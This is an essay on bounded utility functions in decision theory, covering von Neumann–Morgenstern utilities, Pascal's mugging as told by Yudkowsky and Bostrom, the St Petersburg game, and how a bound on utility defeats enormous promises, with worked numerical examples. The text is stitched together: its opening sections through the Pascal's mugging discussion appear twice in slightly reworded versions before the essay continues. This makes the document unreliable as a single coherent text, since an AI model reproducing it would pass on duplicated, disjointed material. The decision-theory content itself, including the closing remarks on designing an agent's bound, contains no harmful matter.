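# Bounded utility functions and the case against astronomical stakes

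## What is a bounded utility function, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The function is bounded if all these numbers lie between fixed lower and upper limits. Some decision theorists and moral philosophers favour such limits because, without them, the standard theory of rational choice commits an agent to giving up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

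On that theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility, an idea that is easiest to follow with money first. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern, gives the example of a fair coin toss that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. The expected value of the toss is half of $6 plus half of −$4, which is $1. Refusing has an expected value of $0, so an agent who cares only about money, and equally about every dollar, accepts.

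Few people care equally about every dollar. Someone with savings of $1,000 may well decline to bet it all on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, although the expected payout is $2,000, because the first thousand dollars matters more to her than the tenth. Expected utility theory allows for this by using utilities in place of dollars. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

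### Where the numbers come from

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, found a way to derive a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ranks the three but doesn't show how far apart they are. Now imagine a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, with the chance of Cardiff rising until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

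Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome that falls between a better and a worse one, she finds some lottery over those two equally good (continuity). Mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference between them (independence). Such a person chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if she never calculates it. The numbers represent the risks she would take for different outcomes, and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling.

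The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and every choice between gambles would stay the same. The same is true of any rescaling of the form u' = a·u + b, where a > 0. Only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, but the gap between 10 and 30 is twice the gap between 10 and 20 on either scale. Similarly, Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three quarters of Cardiff's on both utility scales, but "Cardiff has five times the utility of Amsterdam" holds only on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, ratios of the utilities themselves would be meaningful only if there were a special reason to assign zero to a particular option.

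It follows that a bound of "one million" means nothing until we know what a difference of 1 stands for. But whether a utility function is bounded at all is meaningful, because it affects which gambles an agent will accept. If Amsterdam stays at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and you are indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a one-in-ten chance of a dream holiday, with Amsterdam otherwise, then the dream holiday has a utility of 10. If you are indifferent at one chance in a million, it has a utility of a million. An agent whose utility function has no upper limit will trade Cardiff for any chance of a prize, however slim, if the prize is good enough. If the function has an upper limit, some chances are so slim that no prize would make her accept the trade.

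### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

People often confuse unbounded utility with infinite utility, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of paper clips in existence. Its utility function is unbounded because, for any number, some possible outcome contains more clips than that. But every outcome contains a finite number of clips, so none has infinite utility.

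A second agent also always wants more paper clips, but each new clip adds half as much utility as the one before. The first adds 1/2, the second 1/4, and the third 1/8, so the agent's utility with n clips is 1 − 1/2^n. This function is bounded because the total keeps rising but never reaches 1. An agent with a bounded utility function therefore need not reach a point where it stops wanting more, though some bounded functions do level off completely.

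An outcome has infinite utility if it counts for more than any finite number. In the familiar example, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that because heaven is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it outweighs every earthly sacrifice that belief requires. Continuity excludes such outcomes. If C were infinitely good, every lottery with some chance of C would be better than a modest good B, and a lottery with no chance of C would be worse than B, so no lottery would exactly match B. This argument does not exclude the paper-clip count, because each of its values is finite. The axioms may still rule out unbounded functions, depending on which gambles the theory admits.

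### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, set out to show that Pascal's reasoning goes wrong even without infinity, provided the finite numbers it uses are large.

Ordinary notation is a poor guide to how large. A googol is 10^100, a one followed by a hundred zeros, which is already far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), a one followed by a googol of zeros, so nobody could write it out even with a zero on every atom. Yudkowsky uses a notation due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it:

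- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3↑3, or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.

A tower of only five threes already exceeds a googolplex.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The threat is absurd, so it is very unlikely to be true, but its probability is not small enough to offset the number of people. Yudkowsky suggests multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. The product is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. The fraction has only a few million zeros, whereas a tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), has more than three trillion digits and is itself far smaller than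 3↑↑↑↑3.

He argues that no sensible way of assigning probabilities will make them fall as fast as the stakes grow. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, starts by giving each hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. But 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits, which cuts the probability by a modest factor, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one.

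Yudkowsky accepts cancellation as an answer to the original wager, where every god with an infinite heaven has a rival with another. The stranger's threat also has equally strange counterparts, such as the possibility that he will kill those people only if he *is* paid, but with finite stakes the two probabilities would have to match exactly to cancel. Any difference between them, however small, is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and settles the decision. One commenter under the post gave a reason to expect a difference, which is that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

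Yudkowsky writes that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, though he admits he has no principle to justify refusing. His concern is with an artificial agent. A person can dismiss the stranger on instinct, without a theory, but a program that computes expected utilities by this method has no such instinct, so small differences in probability among the astronomical scenarios will govern everything it does.

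In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise and reduced the numbers to a size one can check. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger begins by offering money. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that such a man would come back tomorrow with ten times the wallet's contents, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents instead. Pascal doubts that the man has 20,000 livres and lowers the probability to match the offer.

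The mugger then offers Pascal happy life instead of money. Pascal has an unbounded utility function, and counts two thousand days of happy life as exactly twice as good as one thousand. This is a strong commitment, since it makes him indifferent between one extra happy day for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand extra happy days. The mugger claims to have magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happy life. He asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 util.

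At a probability of 10^-16, a promise of 10 quadrillion (10^16) happy days would have an expected value of 1 util, the same as the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18), which raises the expected value to 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 utils and gives Pascal an expected net gain of 99. Pascal wonders whether infinity has confused him again, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet.

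The result depends on two features of the story. First, Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears the size of the promise, so he can no longer lower the probability as the promise grows, as he did when the mugger offered livres. Second, his utility function is unbounded, so whatever probability p he names, the mugger need only promise more than 1/p happy days. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel in the same form, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang that uses this method on people who maximise expected utility with unbounded utility functions.

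Arnauld also sees that the problem can arise when no one is choosing the numbers to exploit anyone. He imagines charitable people of a later century who must choose between nets that reliably protect children from fever and a speculative project that would benefit vastly more people if it succeeded. They estimate the probabilities and benefits as honestly as they can, multiply them, and may still find that the speculative project has the higher expected benefit because so many people would gain if it worked. This seems to me the more serious form of the problem, because people do make large decisions using calculations like this, whereas no one in practice pays the mugger.

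## What is a bounded utility function, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function is bounded if all its numbers lie between fixed lower and upper limits. Some decision theorists and philosophers favour such limits because, without them, an agent who follows the standard theory of rational choice must give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

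In expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The idea is easiest to follow with money first. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern, gives the example of a fair coin toss that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. The expected value of the toss is half of $6 plus half of −$4, which is $1. Refusing is worth $0, so an agent who cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, accepts.

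Few people care equally about every dollar. Someone with savings of $1,000 may well decline to stake it all on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, even though the expected payout is $2,000, because the first thousand dollars matters more to her than the tenth thousand. Expected utility theory allows for this by using utilities instead of dollars. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

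### Where the numbers come from

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, found a way to work out a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranks the three but doesn't show how far apart they are. Now imagine a lottery that gives you either Cardiff or Amsterdam, with the chance of Cardiff raised until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

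Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for any person whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome that falls between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is as good as the middle one (continuity). Her preference between two gambles stays the same if each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion (independence). Such a person chooses as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if she never calculates anything. The utility numbers represent the risks she would take to get one outcome rather than another, and they need not measure pleasure or any other feeling.

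The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and every choice between gambles would stay the same. Any rescaling of the form u' = a·u + b, with a positive, works equally well. As with temperature, only ratios of differences are meaningful. The gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and this remains true after converting to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Similarly, Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three quarters of Cardiff's lead on both utility scales, but Cardiff has five times the utility of Amsterdam only on the second. On the first, that ratio is undefined because Amsterdam's utility is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that ratios of the utilities themselves would be meaningful only if there were a special reason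 to assign zero to a particular option.

A bound of "one million" therefore means nothing until we know what a difference of 1 stands for. But whether a utility function is bounded at all makes a difference to which gambles an agent will accept. Suppose Amsterdam still has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, and you are indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a one-in-ten chance of a dream holiday, with Amsterdam otherwise. The dream holiday then has a utility of 10. If you would be indifferent at one chance in a million, it has a utility of a million. An agent whose utility function has no upper limit will give up Cardiff for any chance of a prize, however slim, if the prize is good enough. If the function has an upper limit, some chances are so slim that no prize would persuade her to make the trade.

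### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

People often confuse unbounded utility with infinite utility, but a utility function can be unbounded without assigning infinite utility to any outcome. For example, if an agent wants only paper clips and values each one equally, its utility is the number of paper clips in existence. This function is unbounded because for any number of clips, there is a better outcome with more. But every outcome contains a finite number of clips, so none has infinite utility.

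A second agent also always wants more paper clips, but each new clip adds half as much utility as the one before. The first adds 1/2, the second 1/4, and the third 1/8, so with n clips its utility is 1 − 1/2^n. This function is bounded because the total never reaches 1, even though every clip increases it. An agent with a bounded function therefore need not ever stop wanting more, though some bounded functions do level off completely.

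An outcome has infinite utility when it counts for more than any finite number. The familiar example is the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that since heaven is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it outweighs any earthly sacrifice that belief requires. Continuity excludes such outcomes. If C were infinitely good, every lottery with some chance of C would be better than a modest good B, and a lottery with no chance of C would be worse, so no lottery would exactly match B. Continuity does not exclude the paper-clip count in this way, because each of its values is finite. Whether the axioms still rule out unbounded functions depends on which gambles the theory allows.

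### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Pascal's Mugging* that Pascal's reasoning goes wrong with large finite numbers as well as with infinity.

Ordinary notation is a poor guide to how large. A googol is 10^100, a one followed by a hundred zeros, which is already far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), a one followed by a googol of zeros, so nobody could write it out even with a zero on every atom. Yudkowsky uses a notation due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it:

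- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3↑3, or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.

A tower of only five threes already exceeds a googolplex.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. The threat is absurd and its probability is tiny, but not tiny enough to offset the number of people. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction. The product is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. The multiplication removes only a few million digits, and even a tower of four threes, which is far smaller than 3↑↑↑↑3, has more than three trillion.

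He doubts that probabilities will shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of victims. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis an initial probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A very short program can express 3↑↑↑↑3, and adding another arrow lengthens it by only a few bits. This cuts the probability by a modest factor but increases the number of victims by a vastly larger one.

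One possible reply is that the threat cancels against equally strange possibilities, such as that the stranger will kill those people only if he *does* get the money. Yudkowsky accepts this sort of reply to Pascal's original wager, where every god offering an infinite heaven has a rival offering another. But with finite stakes, the two probabilities would have to match exactly. Even a tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would settle the decision. One commenter on the post suggested that we should expect a difference because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

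Yudkowsky writes that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, though he admits that he has no principle to justify refusing. In the post, he is concerned with an artificial agent. A person can dismiss the stranger without a theory, but a program that computes expected utilities by this method has no other basis for deciding, and small differences in probability among the astronomical scenarios would determine everything it did.

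*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a promise and uses numbers small enough to check. In its dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He first promises to come back tomorrow with ten times the money in it. When pressed, Pascal puts the chance that he will keep this promise at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the money instead. Pascal is not persuaded, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres and lowers the probability to match the larger offer.

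The mugger then offers utility instead of money, claiming magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of it. Pascal has an unbounded utility function, and counts two thousand days of happy life as exactly twice as good as one thousand. This is a strong commitment, since it makes him indifferent between one extra happy day for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand extra happy days. The mugger asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util.

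A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would only let Pascal break even, since the expected gain of 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1 util equals what he loses by giving up his wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18. This raises the expected gain to 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 utils and leaves Pascal 99 utils ahead. Pascal wonders aloud whether infinity has confused him, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

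Pascal may have made two mistakes. First, he committed himself to a probability before he heard the size of the promise, so he could no longer lower the probability as the promise grew, as he had when the mugger was offering livres. Second, his utility function has no upper bound, so whatever probability p he names, the mugger can promise more than 1/p happy days. Yudkowsky's stranger makes threats instead, which require a victim whose utility function has no lower bound. This is why a bounded function has a limit at each end. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel in the same form, has Pascal's friend Arnauld warn him of a gang that works this way.

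Arnauld also sees a problem that doesn't involve criminals. He imagines charitable people of a later century who must choose between nets that reliably protect children from fever and a speculative project that would, if it succeeded, benefit far more people. Nobody is picking the numbers to exploit them. They estimate each option's probability and benefit as honestly as they can and multiply the two, but may still find that the speculative project wins because its potential benefit is so large. This form of the problem is more serious in practice, because it is much harder to say what is wrong with a careful estimate than to walk away from a man in an alley.

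### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a problem related to the mugging in a letter of 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin toss in 1728. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and the prize keeps doubling. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no limit. A player who goes by expected value should therefore pay any price to play, even though she has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4.

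Cramer answered that a sensible person values money by the use she can make of it, and that beyond 10 or 20 million coins, more money is of no use to her. This is a bounded utility function, perhaps the first. If money above 2^24 dollars, about 16.8 million, adds no value, then the first 24 terms contribute a dollar each, all the later terms together contribute one more, and the game is worth $25.

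Cramer knew a flat ceiling would be controversial, and he offered an alternative in which the value of money grows as the square root of the amount. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm in 1738, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. More money is then always better, but each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth should value the game at $4.

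Neither the square root nor the logarithm is bounded, however, and in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example with prizes of $10^2, $10^4, $10^8, $10^16 and so on. If utility is the logarithm of the prize to base 10, these are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, and each again contributes exactly 1 to the sum. A similar game can be constructed for any utility function without an upper limit, since some prize will always be worth at least the 2^n units required for the nth toss. This is impossible if the function has an upper limit, because a gamble's expected utility can never exceed the utility of its best possible prize.

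The St Petersburg game requires infinitely many possible prizes, while the mugger has to offer only one. Every prize is finite in both cases, and the problem arises because the prize can grow at least as fast as its probability falls.

### Three places to intervene

An expected-utility calculation combines utilities and probabilities, and a decision rule picks the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who wants to keep his wallet in Pascal's mugging has to change the utilities, the probabilities or the rule.

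He can change the rule, as the naturalist Buffon did in 1777 when he held that a reasonable person disregards sufficiently improbable outcomes. Or he can change the probabilities, as Pascal did when the mugger's offer rose to 20,000 livres. In reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that because few people can ever affect vast numbers of others, a claim to that power should become less credible as the numbers grow.

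The remaining option is to change the utilities. In 1970, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded, because otherwise the St Petersburg paradox arises. Someone with a bounded utility function can accept that the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise and still refuse to hand over the wallet, because they deny that 10^18 happy days are worth 10^18 times as much as one.

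## How does a bound defeat an enormous promise, and where must it lie?

Suppose that giving the mugger what he wants would cost an agent d units of utility. Let p be the probability that he keeps his promise if she pays, and G the utility she would gain from it. Paying raises her expected utility only if p × G is greater than d. If her utility function is unbounded, the mugger can always make G large enough. If it is bounded, G can never exceed R, the distance between her present utility and the upper limit. She should then refuse every promise, whatever its size, when

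p < d/R.

A bound on utility protects an agent from an enormous promise only if the bound, multiplied by the probability that the promise will be kept, is less than what she is asked to give up. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal puts that probability at 10^-16 and values his wallet at one happy day. He would have kept his wallet if he had thought the best possible life was worth less than 10^16 happy days, or about 27 trillion years of them. With a limit of 10^17 days, the mugger could still have offered him an expected gain of almost ten days in exchange for the wallet.

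The number of lives or days in the promise does not appear in the formula, so the mugger gains nothing by adding arrows to it. The units of utility make no difference either, because d/R is a ratio of differences. But the threshold does depend on the size of the payment. If an agent's threshold for a five-dollar payment is one in 10^13, her threshold for a payment that lowers her utility a million times as much is one in 10^7, and for a cent it is far below one in 10^13. A bound therefore doesn't give her a single probability below which she ignores everything, and a cheap precaution against a very unlikely disaster can still be worth taking.

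Threats work the same way, with R replaced by the distance down to the lower limit. In both cases, p should be the change in probability that paying causes. The chance that the stranger would save all those people even without the money is no reason to pay him.

### A worked example

Consider an agent who cares about how many lives she saves and has the utility function

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K),

where n is the number of lives and K is a positive constant. Her utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. Saving K lives gives her a utility of 0.63, and saving 10K lives gives her 0.99995. The second paper-clip agent described earlier has the same kind of function, with K at about 1.44.

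While n is much smaller than K, the function is almost a straight line, and each life adds about 1/K. If K is 10^10, the value of saving a thousand lives is only about five parts in 100 million less than a thousand times the value of saving one. Since the whole range is 1, the best conceivable outcome is about K times as good as saving one life.

Now suppose she has saved few lives so far and could give her money to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Five dollars is then worth a thousandth of a life, so d is 0.001/K. R is 1, so her threshold is also 0.001/K. The table shows this threshold for three values of K, along with the most a mugger could get from her if she gave his promise a probability of 10^-18. That amount is the cost of saving K × 10^-18 lives through the charity.

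| K | Threshold for paying $5 | Upper limit on what she would pay at a probability of 10^-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^-13 | $0.00005 |
| 10^15 | 10^-18 | $5 |
| 10^20 | 10^-23 | $500,000 |

She refuses to pay five dollars when K is 10^10 but pays when K is 10^20. The crossover is at K = 10^15, where she still narrowly refuses because the value of a promise never quite reaches the limit.

When K is 10^20, the mugger needs to promise about 10^15 lives to get his five dollars. He would need to promise the same number to an agent whose utility is linear in lives, so the bound has no practical effect on the bounded agent's choice. The bound begins to matter as K falls towards the crossover at 10^15. When K is 2 × 10^15, he must promise about 1.4 × 10^15 lives, and when K is below 10^15, no number is enough.

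With this function, the threshold would be the same if she had already saved a great many lives. Each further life would add less utility, but the distance to the limit would have shrunk in the same proportion. Other bounded functions behave differently. If u(n) = n/(n + K), the threshold for five dollars is roughly 0.001/(n + K), so she will pay five dollars for smaller chances as the number of lives she has already saved grows.

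### Hard caps and smooth limits

An agent with a bounded utility function can still prefer saving 2,000 lives to saving 1,000, because her utility can keep rising toward the bound without reaching it. Critics sometimes object that she must at some point stop caring about additional lives, but this confuses a bound that utility approaches with one that it reaches.

Some bounded functions have a hard cap. Suppose an agent counts every life equally up to 10 billion and gives no value to any beyond that. Starting from zero, her threshold for five dollars is 10^-13, just as it is with the smooth function when K is 10^10, so the cap stops the mugger equally well. But she is indifferent between saving 10 billion lives and saving 20 billion, even if saving the extra lives costs nothing. If she has already saved 12 billion, she would not spend a cent to prevent the loss of one billion of them. She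 would also be indifferent to giving the mugger her five dollars, because the lives that money could have saved no longer count.

If utility approaches its bound without ever reaching it, as in 1 − e^(−n/K), the agent prefers 2,000 lives to 1,000, and 3↑↑↑↑3 + 1 lives to 3↑↑↑↑3, when either is certain. She ranks all certain outcomes as an agent with linear utility in lives would, and differs from that agent only in how she ranks gambles.

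To see how much they disagree, suppose each can either save m lives for certain or take a gamble that saves 2m lives if it succeeds and none if it fails. The linear agent takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1/2. The bounded agent needs a chance above 1/(1 + e^(−m/K)). With K at 10^10, this works out as follows:

- For 1,000 lives against 2,000, she needs a chance of 50.0000025 per cent.
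- For 10 billion against 20 billion, she needs 73 per cent.
- For 100 billion against 200 billion, she needs 99.995 per cent.

At the scale of most real decisions, then, the two agents' choices are indistinguishable. The bounded agent would choose saving 1,000 people for certain over a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000 only if K were below about 218. Her demands become much stricter once the numbers pass K, and a separate objection to bounded utility is that they become unreasonably strict.

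It may still seem wrong that the second 100 billion lives should add so little, when each of those people matters as much as anyone in the first 100 billion. One answer, given by jsteinhardt in the comments on komponisto's LessWrong post *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, is that an agent's utilities represent the risks she would take and need not measure how much she wants each outcome. On this view, she can value every life equally and still have a bounded utility function, because she dislikes staking lives on long shots. People who take utility to measure value cannot use this answer and have to accept that each additional life adds less value.

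### Too high or too low

The example also suggests an objection to the whole approach, since nothing seems to determine K. A high bound doesn't solve the problem. An agent with K at 10^100 has a bounded utility function, but she will refuse to pay the mugger five dollars only if she thinks the probability that he'll keep his promise is below 10^-103, and it's hard to see how she could justify a probability that low. A low bound, however, makes her seem indifferent to scale.

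A disaster shows the second half of the objection most clearly. Suppose that a trillion people are about to die, and that five dollars would rescue a thousand of them. The agent values losses with the same function as gains, but with the sign reversed, and K is 10^10. The first thousand deaths would each have lowered her utility by about 10^-10, but so many people are already doomed that saving a thousand now adds only about 4 × 10^-51. She would therefore rather spend the five dollars on a coffee worth 10^-13 to her.

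A more elaborate function can avoid this result. Half of her utility might depend on the number of people saved and half on the *proportion* of those in danger who are saved. Both parts are bounded, so their sum is too. Rescuing a thousand people out of a trillion now adds about 5 × 10^-10, which is 5,000 times the value of the coffee. But rescuing a thousand people adds less through the proportion term when more people are in danger, which is also odd. She must also decide who counts as being in danger, which may be no easier than choosing K.

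How serious the objection is depends on the probability she assigns to the mugger's promise. If it is 10^-18, a wide range of bounds avoids both difficulties. With K at 10^14, she refuses to pay, yet the value she places on saving a population a thousand times the size of today's is within about 4 per cent of a linear agent's. If she thinks the probability is 10^-10, however, K must be below 10^7 for her to refuse every promise. She would then consider saving everyone now alive barely better than saving 100 million people, which seems to me a lot to accept in order to keep five dollars.

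### Reading the bound off preferences

Defenders of bounded utility reply that nobody has to choose K, because an agent's preferences between gambles already determine whether she has a bound and where it lies.

In the same LessWrong discussion, jsteinhardt makes this argument by working backwards from what you would pay to the bound. He or she asks whether any outcome is so bad that you would pay five dollars to avoid a 10^-100 chance of it. If not, no outcome is more than 10^100 times as bad as losing five dollars, so your utility function has a lower limit. A similar question about good outcomes gives an upper limit. The argument doesn't require a worst or best outcome, so utility can approach its limits smoothly. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *probabilities small enough to ignore*, similarly argues that people who turn down bets that will almost certainly never pay off don't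 value those bets enough to take them, "which means they have bounded utility".

This shows that a person who would refuse every such offer has a bound, but not that the bound is low enough to be useful. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, someone who refuses every offer at a probability of 10^-100 could still have a K of 10^97, and with that K she would pay a mugger whose promise had a probability of 10^-18. To show that K is at most 10^15, she has to refuse every possible prize at 10^-18. Many people probably would, but this is a stronger commitment than the one in jsteinhardt's question.

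komponisto objects that a refusal may reflect a person's probabilities instead of her utilities. The worse the outcome in a threat, the less likely it is to begin with, and a stranger's words do little to make it likelier. Someone with an unbounded utility function could therefore turn away every mugger she ever meets. To separate the two explanations, jsteinhardt fixes the probability by stipulation. Suppose that an outcome worth 10^750 units started with a probability of 10^-1000, and that evidence has now raised this to 10^-500. The expected value is 10^250 units. jsteinhardt doubts that anyone would really pay even five dollars for this, but komponisto thinks it sounds like a good deal, given how much evidence it takes to raise a probability by a factor of 10^500.

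At this point they simply differ in preference, and mathematics cannot settle the difference. If komponisto would sincerely pay at any probability, provided the stakes were high enough, then his utility function has no bound. The commenter wedrifid adds that utility functions should determine decisions, "not the reverse", and would be delighted to pay the mugger if paying followed from their own values. wedrifid's utility function is probably bounded too, but wedrifid regards this as a fact about their values, not as a device for avoiding muggers. Similarly, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay on bounded utility functions, offers a bound as one solution to the St Petersburg game, but its author would keep a bound on their own utilities even apart from such thought experiments.

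The reply seems right to me. If someone has consistent preferences and there is some probability at which she would refuse every prize, her bound is no more arbitrary than her other preferences. But finding out where the bound lies is much harder than showing that it exists.

Economists estimate the shape of people's utility functions from their choices. The function 1 − e^(−n/K) has constant absolute risk aversion, equal to 1/K, so a person with this function is equally willing to take a given gamble however much she already has. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) describes a way to calculate how much a person's risk aversion must vary with income to explain her choices, assuming that she maximises expected utility. If it need not vary, a function with constant risk aversion fits her choices. If it must vary, no single value of K could describe her attitude to money, and we would have little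 reason to expect one to describe her attitude to lives.

Even a perfect fit would help little with the mugger. To learn from a choice between saving 1,000 and 2,000 people whether someone's K is 10^10 or 10^20, we would have to detect a difference of 0.0000025 percentage points in the odds she accepts, which is far too small for ordinary choices to reveal. The evidence has to come from questions about astronomical prizes and minute chances. People have no experience with these and may answer differently on different days. Some defenders propose to set the bound by the precision of the agent's probabilities instead.

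A person's preferences may also be inconsistent, so that they don't determine a bound. She might insist that a 50 per cent chance of saving twice as many people is always exactly as good as saving the smaller number for certain, and also that no prize is worth five dollars at a probability of 10^-18. No utility function fits both preferences. She has to give up one of them before she can work out a bound, and the reply does not settle which.

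### When someone is designing the agent

The designer of an agent that maximises expected utility cannot infer the bound from the agent's preferences, because she decides what those preferences are. The natural suggestion is to use her own preferences. If she wants the agent to refuse every five-dollar offer whose probability of being honoured is below p, and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, she can set the bound K to 0.001/p. She then has to decide which risks she wants the agent to take on her behalf, which is easier than deciding how good the best conceivable outcome would be.

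But suppose the designer sincerely values lives linearly and adds a bound only because she doesn't want her agent to pay muggers. If she objects because she doesn't trust the agent's probabilities, she should try to improve them. If she would object even with the right probabilities, then she doesn't have linear preferences over gambles, and the bound reflects her own preferences. The reply works in the second case but not in the first, where the bound is a safety measure and she must defend it by its consequences.

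The designer may also have reason not to copy her own bound into the agent. One person's limited concern for strangers does little harm when billions of other people each care about someone else. An agent that makes decisions for all of them would apply the same limit to everyone, though the people affected may have very different bounds or none. The designer can't use their preferences to choose the agent's bound until she decides how to combine them.

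A mistake about K could also be harder to correct in the agent than in a person. Suppose the designer sets K at 10^10 and the universe later turns out to have room for 10^20 good lives. Once the agent has brought about 10^11 of them, it has 99.995 per cent of the utility it could ever get, and it would refuse to accept even a 0.01 per cent chance of losing them all in order to create the rest. A person in this position might realise that she cares about those further lives more than she had thought, and revise her estimate of her bound. An agent that simply maximises its existing function would instead treat the discovery as a reason to be careful.

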